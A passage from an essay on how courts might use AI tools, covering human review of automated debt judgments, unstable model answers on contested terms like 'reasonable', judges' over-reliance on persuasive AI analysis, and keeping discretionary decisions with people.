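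This works only if the people with wrong results notice and complain. In the Los Angeles debt cases, the defendants never responded to the claim, and few of them are likely to appeal. Although the fairly clear statutory requirements seem to make these cases ideal for a machine, a court there has good reason to keep a person checking files, or at least a large random sample, however accurate the tool becomes.

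When the law depends on a contested standard such as "reasonable", the tool's accuracy is hard even to define. A US appeal judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this and found the answer helpful, though the case did not depend on it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that models' answers to such questions are unstable and poorly aligned with human judgements.

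A person should decide these questions, but formal control won't be enough. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn that uncertainty may make judges rely on AI more in hard cases, where it is more likely to fail. In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, the Californian judge Schwartz (2026) describes a related danger, "discretion flattening", in which persuasive AI analysis leaves less room for a judge's own view. Neither has measured the effect in courts, but both warnings are consistent with what happened when ordinary people read explanations of wrong answers.

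A tool can still be useful here if it shows how close the question is. It could run the parties' arguments several times in both orders and report how often the result changed. If the answer flipped in four runs out of ten, the judge would know not to rely on it. A stable answer would be weaker evidence about whether to rely on the tool, since a model can be consistently wrong.

Consistency matters because two tenants with the same claim shouldn't get different results from judges in neighbouring courtrooms. A court could use a tool to find such differences after the judges have decided, and discuss them, without letting the tool set the standard. This would give up some of the consistency a machine could provide, but would keep the standard open to argument.

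The law sometimes deliberately leaves a choice to a person's discretion, such as how much a 19-year-old's youth should shorten his sentence. A model's prediction of reoffending can inform that choice, but no fact settles it, so a tool cannot make it more accurately than a person. Posner likewise wants a person to toss the coin in close calls "so we can argue about it."

Few cases fall into only one category. A claim may depend on a firm deadline, a disputed email, a reasonable time for repairs and a discretionary award of costs. A court could let software calculate the deadline and have the judge decide what the email meant. If she departs from the software on the deadline, she should have to explain why, since the software is probably right. She should record her own view on the reasonable time and the costs before she sees the software's recommendations.
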